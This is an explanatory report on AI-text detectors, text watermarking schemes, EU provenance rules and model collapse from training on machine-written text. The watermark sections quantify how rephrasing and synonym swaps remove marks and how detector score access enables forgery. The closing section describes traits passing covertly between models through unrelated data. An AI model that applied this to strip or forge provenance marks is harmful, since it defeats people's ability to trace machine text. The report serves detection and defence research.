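Commercial detectors do much better. Pangram 4, a paid product from the company behind Open Pangram, caught 70.8 percent of the same non-English texts and flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found a similar gap. Open-source tools misclassified up to 78 percent of human text, while an earlier version of Pangram made almost no errors. But Pangram 4 is priced by the word, so Visokay and colleagues could not afford to run it on all five million of their pages.

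Test collections may also overstate a detector's accuracy. Binoculars flags only 8 to 13 percent of the pages that Open Pangram flags in the most recent crawls. If it caught 72 percent of machine-written web pages, as it does with machine text in RAID, the overlap should be several times larger. Either Binoculars misses most of the machine text now on the web, or a great many of Open Pangram's flags are wrong. In the team's statistical model, the first explanation accounts for most of the discrepancy.

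### Who is wrongly flagged

The best-known false positives are essays by people writing in a second language. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors marked 48 to 76 percent of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, as machine-written. Simple vocabulary and common phrasing make such essays predictable. But the detector Binoculars correctly classified 99.67 percent of essays from a forum for English learners, and did equally well on versions with corrected grammar.

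Open Pangram wrongly flags 28.5 percent of human-written web pages that combine English with another language, the highest rate measured for any group of web pages. Many of these may be ordinary pages with a menu or footer in a second language, so the figure does not show how the detector treats bilingual authors. A filter built on this detector would still throw out a lot of human writing from bilingual sites.

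The best commercial tools are less likely to mistake published authors' work for machine text. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three of them, in the versions available in June 2026, on 495 passages by 99 bloggers, scientists and fiction writers with substantial published records. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6 percent, and a test on established writers gives little evidence about students or second-language writers.

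### Imitation, rewriting and newer models

Epoch AI also had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write two sets of passages. For one set, the researchers showed each model five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style, on a subject of the model's choosing. For the other, they gave the same model only a short, plain request on the same topic. The three detectors each missed between 0 and 2 of the 297 passages written from plain requests. Of the 297 imitations, Pangram missed 10 percent, GPTZero 11 percent and Originality.ai 18 percent. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to detect. Pangram missed 48 percent of Gemini's, although that figure is based on 33 passages.

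These results suggest that a commercial detector can keep up with new models while its maker keeps updating it, but they may not hold for a detector that is no longer updated. Open Pangram was trained on text from models released in 2025, and its sensitivity to fully machine-written English was measured on collections that contain no text from 2026 models. When Thai and colleagues tested their best version on text from a Llama model it had not trained on, its score for sorting human, edited and machine text fell from 0.904 to 0.850, where 1 is perfect. The drop was modest, but the Llama model was older than some of the models used in training. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, report 94.2 percent accuracy in a test that included unfamiliar models and paraphrased text, but the newest models they used, GPT-4 and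 Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old.

Having a model rewrite machine text may not hide it, because the rewrite is also machine text. In Thai and colleagues' test, one such rewrite lowered the average score by only 0.05, while editing by human experts lowered it by 0.33. With *MixDetect* (2026), a newer detector that scores each word, human edits also lower the score of machine text, but they hardly change the score of another person's writing. These were ordinary edits, however, and someone who tests each draft against a detector could probably lower the score further.

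### Text that people and models both wrote

Thai and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing requests were for changes to the user's own text.

A detector can in principle find where a text switches from human to machine writing. In *HACo-Det*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase passages inside 11,200 human texts, then tested how well detectors could label each word as human or machine-written. Methods based on predictability averaged 0.462, on a scale where random guessing scored 0.433 and 1 is perfect. They probably scored low because a single word gives them too little to average over. The best trained classifier reached 0.831.

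When a model rephrases a person's paragraph, no boundary separates the human text from the machine text, and detectors give conflicting results. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors on 258 English essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model's help. The model had typically produced 77 percent of the tokens. Open Pangram flagged 94 percent of the texts, while Binoculars flagged 34 percent. Counts of "AI content" therefore depend partly on which detector the researchers chose.

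A graded score avoids forcing a choice between human and machine, but it measures only how much the wording changed. *MixDetect* separates how much of a text an editor touched from how heavily the editor changed those parts, since light polishing throughout can give the same total as one rewritten paragraph. Neither measure shows where the facts came from. In Thai and colleagues' test on texts edited with Grammarly, a writing assistant, the instruction "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. Those two high-scoring edits differ greatly for a reader deciding what to believe, because a faithful summary adds no new claims, while a request for more detail can lead the model to invent some.

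### What a flag on one page is worth

When few pages are machine-written, even a good detector can be wrong about half of the pages it flags. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. If 1,000 of 10,000 pages are machine-written, it correctly flags 900 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human pages, so 91 percent of its flags are right. If only 100 are machine-written, it correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 human pages, so only 48 percent of its flags are right.

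By Bayes' rule, a flag from this detector multiplies the odds of machine origin by 90, so the final odds also depend on the odds before the flag. Open Pangram's flags are weaker evidence. The last three rows of the table combine its false positive rates with the August 2026 shares from the Visokay study, on the assumption that its 72 percent sensitivity on RAID holds everywhere.

| Pages tested | Machine-written share | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flags that are right |
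|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10% | 90% | 1% | 91% |
| Example above | 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| English-only pages | 33% | 72% | 4.5% | 89% |
| .gov pages | 6% | 72% | 3.4% | 57% |
| English plus another language | 20% | 72% | 28.5% | 39% |

A second detector of a different kind helps reduce false alarms. On the pages from before 2022, Open Pangram and Binoculars made their mistakes independently, and only 0.3 percent of English and bilingual pages were flagged by both. But a rule requiring both flags would now miss most of the pages that Open Pangram catches.

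In October 2026, days after the Caine Prize for African Writing was awarded, its organizers put the winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as machine-written. The author denies using AI, and the review had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case. To interpret the flag, the organizers would need to know how many entries are machine-written and how often the detector flags human stories like this one, and they couldn't learn either by running the same detector again.

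### Why a share is easier to estimate than a verdict

To estimate the share of machine-written pages, one needs to know how many flags are wrong, but not which ones. Suppose the 90 percent detector flags 18,900 pages out of a million. If its false positive rate is 1 percent, the correction for detector error used in the Visokay study gives a machine-written share of 1 percent, or 10,000 pages. About 9,900 of the flags are mistakes, but the estimated total is still right. With a million pages sampled independently, chance would typically move the estimate by less than 0.02 percentage points.

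A larger sample, however, does not fix a wrong error rate. If the detector flagged 1.5 percent of human pages, the same correction would give a share of about 1.6 percent instead of 1 percent. The crawls from before 2022 help because they give the rate for real menus, blogs and product pages, which was at least three times the rate measured on the test collections.

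## Watermarks and signed provenance, and what they can show

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the company running a model adds to the model's word choices as it generates text. Only someone with the company's secret key can test for it. The test's false positive rate can be calculated with a formula, whereas detectors that rely on wording make more mistakes on some kinds of pages than on others.

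### The green-list scheme

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a random draw picks one. In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland proposed watermarking text by biasing that draw. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Before each draw, a program combines a key with the last few tokens and uses the result to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, usually of equal size. The sorting looks random, but anyone with the key can repeat it exactly. The program then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, δ.

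With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the probability of a green token was 50 percent before, it is now 88 percent. The lists change with the preceding tokens, so no word is always green and a reader sees no pattern.

To test a text, the detector rebuilds the lists from the key and counts the green tokens, without needing the model. In unmarked text each token has a 50 percent chance of being green, so the count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Slightly under 0.2 percent of unmarked 100-token texts would contain 65 or more green tokens.

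This calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, but repetition breaks that assumption. If a page repeats a slogan twenty times, the same words get the same colors each time. Detectors therefore count each combination of token and preceding tokens only once. Some keys also favor common phrases by chance. Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 keys for each setup, kept the one that behaved best on unmarked text, and checked the false positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

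### The Gumbel-max scheme

The green-list scheme makes some words more likely than the model intended. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed an alternative in 2022, Gumbel-max, that keeps every token's probability the same when averaged over all possible keys. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, give the rule. The key and the preceding tokens determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. If *p* is the probability that the model gives the token, the program picks the token with the largest value of

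*r*^(1/*p*).

Suppose a sentence begins "The soup was too", and the model gives "salty" a probability of 60 percent and "thin" 40 percent. If the key produces 0.5 for "salty" and 0.8 for "thin", their values are 0.31 and 0.57, so the program writes "thin". Over all possible keys, the program would still write "salty" 60 percent of the time.

The detector recomputes *r* for each token that actually appears in the text and adds up

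*S* = sum of −log(1 − *r*).

In unmarked text, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each term averages 1, and the total for *n* tokens follows a Gamma(*n*, 1) distribution, with a mean of *n* and a standard deviation of √*n*. In marked text, *r* tends to be high because the rule favors high values. The 0.8 for "thin", for example, adds 1.61 to the total.

For an unmarked passage of 200 tokens, *S* averages 200 with a standard deviation of about 14. To keep the false positive rate to one in a thousand, the detector should flag the passage only if *S* is above about 247. Whether a marked passage exceeds this threshold depends on how much choice the model had. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half (an even choice) adds 1.5 on average, and a token that was certain adds 1 on average, as in unmarked text. With 200 even choices, *S* would average 300 and the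 detector would almost always catch the passage. With 40 even choices and 160 certain tokens, *S* would average only 220, and the detector would catch about 4 percent of such passages. Longer passages are easier to detect because the average excess in *S* grows in proportion to *n*, while the standard deviation grows only with √*n*. The detector would catch about 90 percent of 2,000-token articles with the same mix.

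At a rate of one false flag per thousand human-written pages, a detector would wrongly flag a million pages in a billion. To expect only one false flag, it would have to raise its threshold for 200 tokens to about 297. It would then miss almost half of watermarked passages even when all 200 token choices were evenly balanced.

### Who watermarks text

A practical drawback of pure Gumbel-max is that the key and the preceding tokens determine the next token, so a model tends to give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Providers have therefore adopted variants. Google's SynthID-Text runs a tournament among candidate tokens, and numbers derived from the key decide each round. Meta's TextSeal uses Gumbel-max with two keys and picks one at random for each token.

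OpenAI's textGrain limits how much of the randomness in word choice the key can control. Xiang Li, first author of its technical report, gave a simplified example in a Chinese newspaper article, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). In the example, a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent and the other half lower it to 30. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely. Any one key leaves a bias that a detector can find, but the model can still write either word.

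Leaving that freedom makes the mark easier to lose, at least in theory. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, study very long texts after editing. Suppose a text has *n* tokens, ε is the share that still carry the mark, and Δ is the probability the model gave to tokens other than its top choice. Ignoring constant factors, a Gumbel-max mark remains detectable while ε²Δ is above 1/*n*, whereas a basic textGrain mark requires εΔ to be above 1/√*n*. In a text of 10,000 tokens with Δ at 10 percent, about 3 percent of tokens must still carry the mark for Gumbel-max and about 10 percent for textGrain.

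Several large providers now use these methods:

- **Google** has deployed SynthID-Text in Gemini, according to Fernandez and colleagues.
- **Anthropic** uses a version of SynthID-Text, as it explains in Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The list of supported models in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* runs from Claude Fable 5.2 back to Claude Opus 3, and the marking applies worldwide. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.
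- **OpenAI** announced textGrain on October 5, 2026, in OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union would carry the mark by default within weeks. Developers anywhere can switch it on for some models, but it is off unless they do.
- **Meta** uses TextSeal in production, according to Milis and colleagues, most of whom work there.

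Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, 2026, describes another Gumbel-max variant. Its detector finds 91 to 95 percent of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. This research result does not establish that Mistral's products already mark their text.

Watermarks seem to reduce quality very little. Anthropic describes a test in which Google watermarked part of Gemini's live traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

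### Short and predictable text

OpenAI's own results show that its detector works better on longer passages. Rijo reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1 percent, it found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where often only one symbol can correctly come next.

Facts are also hard to watermark because they leave little choice of words. In Anthropic's example, a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work has reached "Principia". The only right continuation is "Mathematica", so the watermark can't influence the choice. Code, apart from its comments, is similarly constrained. The watermark in an encyclopedia entry is therefore mostly in the phrasing, with very little in the names and dates.

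Translations and summaries also leave a model less freedom than an essay does. Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026), in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, tested a green-list watermark on both. At settings that preserved quality, the detector found only 37 percent of marked translations and 30 percent of marked summaries. Their alternative chooses between whole sentences instead of single tokens, since a sentence often has several good translations even when each word seems to have no alternative. It raised detection to 77 percent for translations and 100 percent for summaries, but it takes more computing because it generates several candidates for each sentence.

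### Editing, paraphrase and translation

樊 reports that in OpenAI's tests on 400-token texts, replacing 10 percent of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing 25 percent cut it to 17 percent. An edit does more damage than the number of changed words suggests, because each token's score also depends on the tokens before it. If it depends on the previous three tokens, changing one token spoils up to four scores. Randomly changing 10 percent of tokens would then leave about two-thirds of the scores intact, and changing 25 percent would leave about a third.

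Milis and colleagues measured how often edits removed four watermarks (Gumbel-max and green-list, each with one key and with two). They watermarked 1,000 answers from a small open model, averaging 360 tokens, and set the false positive rate at 0.1 percent. Without access to a detector, having another model rephrase the text removed the watermark from 70 to 95 percent of the answers, while replacing 10 percent of the words removed it from only 1.5 to 34 percent.

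For the one-key Gumbel-max watermark that last figure was 1.5 percent, which makes textGrain look much more fragile. The direction of the difference agrees with the theory, but the two tests used different models and texts. The difference may have arisen because Milis and colleagues' small model, sampling with full randomness, had more choices in which to embed a watermark.

Translation can remove a watermark or add one. If someone runs a watermarked article through a different company's translator, the original watermark may disappear. If Claude translates a historian's article, Claude chooses every word of the new version, so the historian's research ends up with a machine's watermark. Proofreading usually doesn't add a detectable watermark, because a few corrected commas give the detector too little to find.

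### Unmarked models and separate keys

A watermark works only if whoever runs the model applies it. People who download an open-weight model control the sampling and can leave the watermark out, as can developers who don't switch on OpenAI's option. Watermarking also poses a commercial problem, as Willison (2024) pointed out early. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not, and anyone determined to cheat could move to an unmarked model.

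Regulation weakens that objection for providers in the European market, but it doesn't affect text already online. Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026 and OpenAI in October. Much of the machine text that Visokay and colleagues counted in August 2026 must therefore be unmarked, even before accounting for watermarks lost to editing.

Each key also detects only its own provider's watermark. Claude's detector cannot recognize text from ChatGPT, whether or not that text has a watermark. Both companies limit access to their detectors, mainly to researchers and other approved organizations, so a developer filtering a crawl would need separate permission from each. Running more detectors produces more false alarms. Five detectors with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent each would together flag about 0.5 percent of human-written pages, or five million in a billion.

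### Forgery and public detectors

Providers keep detectors private partly to prevent forgery, in which someone adds a provider's mark to text that its model did not write. A forger might do this to blame a company for a defamatory statement. Milis and colleagues tested how much access to a detector would help a forger, comparing no access, a yes-or-no verdict, and a score for every token. The ranges in the table cover the four watermarks.

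| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no verdict | Token-level scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70–95% | 81–99% | 99–100% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | 1.5–34% | 1.6–40% | 16–99% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0–0.4% | 0.3–1.1% | 6–79% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% | 1–56% |

Keeping a watermark detector secret does little to prevent removal, since plain rephrasing works most of the time. Secrecy matters much more for forgery, which almost never succeeded without the detector's token-level scores. However, an attacker can sometimes learn a watermark from a large collection of marked text, without any detector. In Milis and colleagues' tests, this worked on most texts when the watermark depended on the previous two tokens, but on at most 3 percent when it depended on the previous three.

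One proposed defense against forged watermarks is to mark each text with two keys and publish only one. Each token uses one of the keys at random, so the two keys' detection scores should be roughly equal in a text that nobody has tampered with. A forger guided by the public detector raises the public score without changing the private one. To judge whether a gap between the scores is suspicious, the provider randomly swaps the two scores at each token, repeats this 50,000 times, and counts how often a gap as large arises by chance.

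This catches most forgers who don't know about the comparison. Forgers who know about it and can see token-level scores can keep the gap small. The best of them got 45 percent of their texts past both tests. When forgers saw only a yes-or-no verdict, their success rate stayed near chance. These results support a public detector that gives only a verdict, perhaps with a limit on queries.

Splitting the signal between two keys weakens the public test, because each key has only half of it. After blind rephrasing, the public detector missed 92 percent of marked texts, compared with 82 percent for the detector using both keys. Cryptographers have designed marks that anyone could check and nobody could forge, but so far these either break under light editing or are impractical to build.

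### Why signed metadata does not stay with text

Images and other files can carry a more informative record. C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an open standard for attaching to a file a record of who made it, with what tool and when. The issuer signs the record cryptographically, so software can verify who issued it and whether anyone has changed it. Camera makers, news organizations and AI companies use the standard.

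A signed provenance record is attached to the content and can be separated from it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes and screenshots among the ways the record can be lost. OpenAI therefore also adds an invisible watermark to its images.

Plain text has nowhere to store a signed provenance record. When someone copies three paragraphs from a signed PDF into a web form, they copy only the characters. A training pipeline that extracts the main text of a page does much the same. A publisher could sign the original file, and a crawler could check the signature when it downloads the file and store the result separately. But the signature would cover only that exact version, and a rewrite on another site would have no link to it.

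A signature that survives can be more useful than a watermark for deciding what to believe, because a valid signature from a newspaper identifies a publisher whose record a system can check. It doesn't show that the article is accurate, since a newspaper can sign a mistake. The help page for OpenAI's verification tool also warns that a provenance signal does not guarantee accuracy.

### What the European rules require

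Many providers began marking text in 2026 mainly because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. The article sets different rules for the company behind a model and the organization that publishes its output.

Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can identify them as artificial. According to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to comply, and obligations to make watermark detection interoperable start on February 2, 2027. If this leads to shared detection tools, developers may no longer need to approach each provider separately.

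Publishers have a narrower duty. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), they must clearly label machine-written text only if it informs the public on matters of public interest and no person has reviewed it or taken editorial control. A shop's machine-written product descriptions and a news report checked by an editor would normally need no visible label.

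The June 2026 Code of Practice sets out practical steps for meeting both duties. It is voluntary, but Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it is adequate for demonstrating compliance. Anthropic says the code has around 190 signatories.

### Traces in models trained on marked text

A model trained on watermarked text can pick up some of the watermark's pattern, an effect researchers call radioactivity. In watermarked text, certain tokens, called green tokens, follow certain others slightly more often than they otherwise would. A model that learns to predict this text learns those preferences, so its own output contains a small excess of green tokens even though nobody watermarked it.

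The holder of the original key can look for the excess with the same test, given enough output. Suppose the new model writes 51 percent green tokens instead of 50. In 100 tokens that is one extra green token, too few to notice. The expected excess would reach the one-in-a-thousand threshold after about 24,000 tokens.

Authors and publishers can use watermarks to find out whether a developer trained on their work. Before releasing a document, they have a model reword it to add a watermark, and they later test the suspect model for traces of that watermark. Fernandez and colleagues found that such rewording could leave a strong watermark in books and Wikipedia articles while preserving their meaning, but that it worked less well on code. Researchers have applied the same idea to documents that a system retrieves to answer a question, and to test questions that leak into training data.

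Radioactivity also makes a positive result slightly harder to interpret. If an unrelated model's output were 51 percent green, three or four in every thousand of its 400-token passages would cross the one-in-a-thousand threshold.

### What a mark does to the odds

A valid mark is good evidence that a particular provider's model produced or reworked the text. Anthropic claims no more than this, because a person may have asked Claude only to translate or summarize something, and someone may have changed the result afterwards.

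A missing watermark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. Suppose half of the pages on a subject are machine-written, a quarter of those come from watermarked models, and the detectors find 60 percent of the marks. The detectors then flag 15 percent of the machine-written pages. If together they also wrongly flag 0.1 percent of human-written pages, a flag multiplies the odds that a page is machine-written by 150, while the absence of a flag multiplies them by only 0.85. A page that started with a 50 percent chance of being machine-written would still have a 46 percent chance if no detector flagged it.

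Neither result of a watermark check shows whether the page is true. Knowing which model was used may help if a system also has a record of that model's accuracy on similar questions, but the watermark doesn't provide that record. It also doesn't reveal whether someone later changed the facts. If someone changes a dose from 5 milligrams to 50 in a long watermarked article, nearly all of the watermark remains, and the detector will still correctly report that Claude helped write it.

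## What training on machine text does to a model

Training a model on a recent web crawl means training it partly on the output of earlier models, and some of the new model's output will end up in later crawls. This loop can cause what researchers call model collapse, in which a model loses rare content first and general quality later. How much it loses depends largely on what else is in the corpus.

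### One hundred numbers at a time

In a simple analogy, a normal distribution, or bell curve, stands for the model, and numbers drawn from it stand for its corpus. We start with a curve that has a variance of 1 and draw 100 numbers from it. We then fit a new bell curve to those numbers, using their mean and their average squared distance from that mean. Finally, we discard the numbers, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve, and repeat the process.

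Each fit is slightly too narrow on average, because the mean of 100 numbers lies closer to those numbers than the true mean does. With *M* numbers, each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/*M*, which is 0.99 here. After 100 rounds it is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent of the original. Most runs end below that, with a median of about 13 percent, because a few runs with high variance pull up the average.

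Rare values decline most. At the start, about one number in 370 lies more than three units from the center. Once the variance has fallen to 37 percent of its original value, only about one in 1.4 million does.

Statisticians usually correct for the narrow fit by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance at 1. But *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. An average can stay the same while almost every run shrinks. If a coin toss decides whether a number is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5, its expected value never changes. But one toss of each kind multiplies it by 0.75, and a long series takes it toward zero.

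Now suppose that each round keeps all the earlier data and adds *M* = 100 new numbers, and that the next curve is fitted to the whole pool. In round *i* the new batch is 1/*i* of the data, and Ott shows that the expected variance, without the correction, is multiplied by 1 − 1/(*Mi*²). The total loss is roughly 1 percent × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds 1.65 percent.

| Rounds | Expected variance if new numbers replace old ones | Expected variance if all numbers stay |
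|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% |

Keeping the original data limits the loss of accuracy, but adding machine data doesn't bring the fit closer to the truth, because it provides no new information. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that the expected squared error of the fitted mean stays between one and two times that of the first fit, however much machine data is added.

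### From the first warning to the replies

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2024) brought the problem to wide attention. One of its arguments concerns rare items. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about a particular dialect, and each round's corpus has 1,000 documents. There is a 37 percent chance that a round's corpus includes no such document. A model that matches that corpus exactly will never write about the dialect, and neither will its successors.

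They also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, later models still learned part of the task but predicted real articles less well. When they mixed in a random 10 percent of the original text each round, the decline was minor.

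The proof for the bell curve assumes a fixed sample size and a corpus that contains only the previous model's output. The web meets neither condition, since old human pages stay in the archives and people keep writing new ones. The experiment generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so probably removed some variety itself.

A preprint of the work had circulated since 2023, and replies appeared before the *Nature* article did. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models (9 million to 125 million weights) from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other they were added to them.

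"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) reports that replacing the original training stories with model-written ones made every later model worse, while adding model-written stories to the originals left the error equal or lower. The larger corpus did not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large collections of purely synthetic stories also got worse, though more slowly. The paper also proves that, for linear regression, the error has a fixed upper limit if the data accumulate.

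This setup is closer to the web, but harsher in one respect because no new human text is added. It also depends on keeping all the original data, and average error can hide the loss of rare content. When the team repeated the experiment with images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the later models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the experiment didn't test the full variety of human text.

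### Why small shares can still matter

Later in 2024, Dohmatob and colleagues revived the concern by proving what they called strong model collapse. According to Wang's summary in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026), even a small share of synthetic data can trigger collapse. "Collapse" here means that beyond some point, adding more data of the same mix stops reducing the error. Similarly, if 1 percent of measurements come from an instrument that reads 10 units too high, the overall average will be about 0.1 units too high however many measurements there are.

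The result concerns regression and assumes that the synthetic source's errors persist and that the learner treats all data alike. The second assumption holds for web text, because most machine text is unlabeled. It is less clear whether the first holds, because newer models make fewer mistakes and different models' mistakes partly cancel out. But the error correlations measured between models suggest that much of the error would remain.

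Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. One group trained an image generator on its own output, and the generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The group called this collapse because the error had risen at all. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, so they read the same result as evidence against it. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic versions of collapse unlikely for large models, whose developers keep adding data and improving its quality, but they take the loss of rare content seriously.

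Turgeman and Tirer's theory, published in November 2026, is closer to how crawling works. Each round adds a batch of real and machine-made numbers to the pool, and the fit weights them all equally because their origins are unknown. If any fixed share of each batch is real, even 1 percent, the fitted curve eventually converges on the true one. The machine-made numbers come from the current fit, which improves as real data arrive, so their error also shrinks.

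"Eventually" can mean a very long time when most of the data are machine-written. If machine data make up less than half of each batch, halving the squared error takes twice as much data, the same as with real data alone. It takes 4 times as much at 75 percent machine data, 32 times at 90 percent, and about 10^15 times at 99 percent. If between a third and a half of new web pages are machine-written, as estimated earlier, the web would be just below the point where learning starts to slow.

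That comparison is loose, because the theory assumes the true distribution is a bell curve and that the model can represent it perfectly. In the team's test with an image generator, every mix that included real images improved on the starting quality. When machine-made images were a large share of the mix, however, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) seems more pessimistic, citing evidence that small, fixed shares of real data are not enough to stop the decline. Whether the old data stay in the pool may explain the disagreement, since it makes a large difference in the bell-curve case. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) study a worst case, in which an opponent can feed a generator's past outputs back to it as if they were genuine examples. They prove that this does no harm if a fixed number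 of genuine examples would have been enough for every possible target language. Under weaker guarantees, they construct cases in which the feedback makes success impossible. In their safe strategy, the generator ignores anything it has produced before, much as a developer might discard text with its own watermark, but this helps little against the unmarked output of other companies' models.

Experiments have so far covered only small language models. Wang ran 192 training sequences with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that damage grew with the share of machine-written text. Distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences in a text divided by the total number, fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Mixing the output of several models instead of using one helped slightly when all the training text was machine-written, but not when half of it was. Training on web text from many chatbots may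 therefore be little safer than training on text from one.

### Machine text that developers add on purpose

While some researchers studied machine text as a contaminant, others deliberately added it to training corpora. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) was motivated by the fact that developers discard up to 99 percent of a crawl as low quality. The team took Common Crawl pages that had passed simple rules, such as limits on length and repetition, and had Llama-3.3-70B identify each page's purpose and write an improved version. They then scored the rewrites with a classifier and kept the top 10 percent.

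They trained new models on the best 10 percent of the original pages, on the best rewrites, or on both. Each comparison used the same total amount of training, so models with less text repeated it more often. Each score below is an average over 22 tests, where 0 means random guessing and 1 means a perfect result.

| Model size (weights) | Best web pages | Best rewrites | Both | Twice as much web text |
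|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.289 | 0.270 | 0.299 | 0.294 |
| 3 billion | 0.362 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.369 |
| 7 billion | 0.420 | not tested | 0.445 | 0.425 |

Training on rewrites alone gave worse results than training on real pages, but the mixture beat both, as well as twice as much web text. About 82 percent of the added rewrites came from pages that the developers' usual filter would have discarded. The 3-billion-weight model reached 0.375 with 60 percent web text and 40 percent rewrites, but only 0.364 with an equal mix.

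*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) searched for the best proportions more systematically. The best share of high-quality rephrased text was consistently about 30 percent, with Common Crawl making up the rest. The best share of textbook-style synthetic text was often below 5 percent in the smaller setups, though it rose with scale.

These results don't contradict the work on collapse, because the developers bring in information that a closed loop lacks. Each rewrite starts from a real page, and the rewriting model is much larger than the models that learn from it, so some of the gain may be knowledge passed down from the larger model. The developers also know which text is synthetic, so they can change its share or remove it if test scores fall. With machine text from a crawl, they don't know which model wrote it or what instructions it was given, and the same answer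 may appear on hundreds of sites. Publishers do select what they post, but they may be choosing what attracts visitors.

How much a filter helps depends on what it checks. Suppose a model writes 100 passages, of which 80 are accurate, and a fact-checker passes 95 percent of the accurate ones and 20 percent of the inaccurate ones. That leaves 76 accurate passages and 4 inaccurate ones, so accuracy rises from 80 to 95 percent. A filter for clear writing that passes accurate and inaccurate passages equally often would leave accuracy at 80 percent. The classifier in *Recycling the Web* is closer to the filter for clear writing, because it did not check facts and learned to favor text that resembles instruction data and popular Reddit explanations.

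### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Even accurate text can change a model in unexpected ways. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for a certain animal, such as the owl, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked about animals, the student favored the same one.

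Their explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same model. If the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change *d*, its output on any input differs from the student's by about *g* · *d*, where *g* describes how the output responds to each weight. Training the student to match that output moves its weights in the direction (*g* · *d*)*g*. The overlap between this movement and *d* is (*g* · *d*)², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, even on numbers, therefore tends to move the student toward the teacher's weights, including those behind its preference for owls. The argument doesn't apply to a student that started from different weights.

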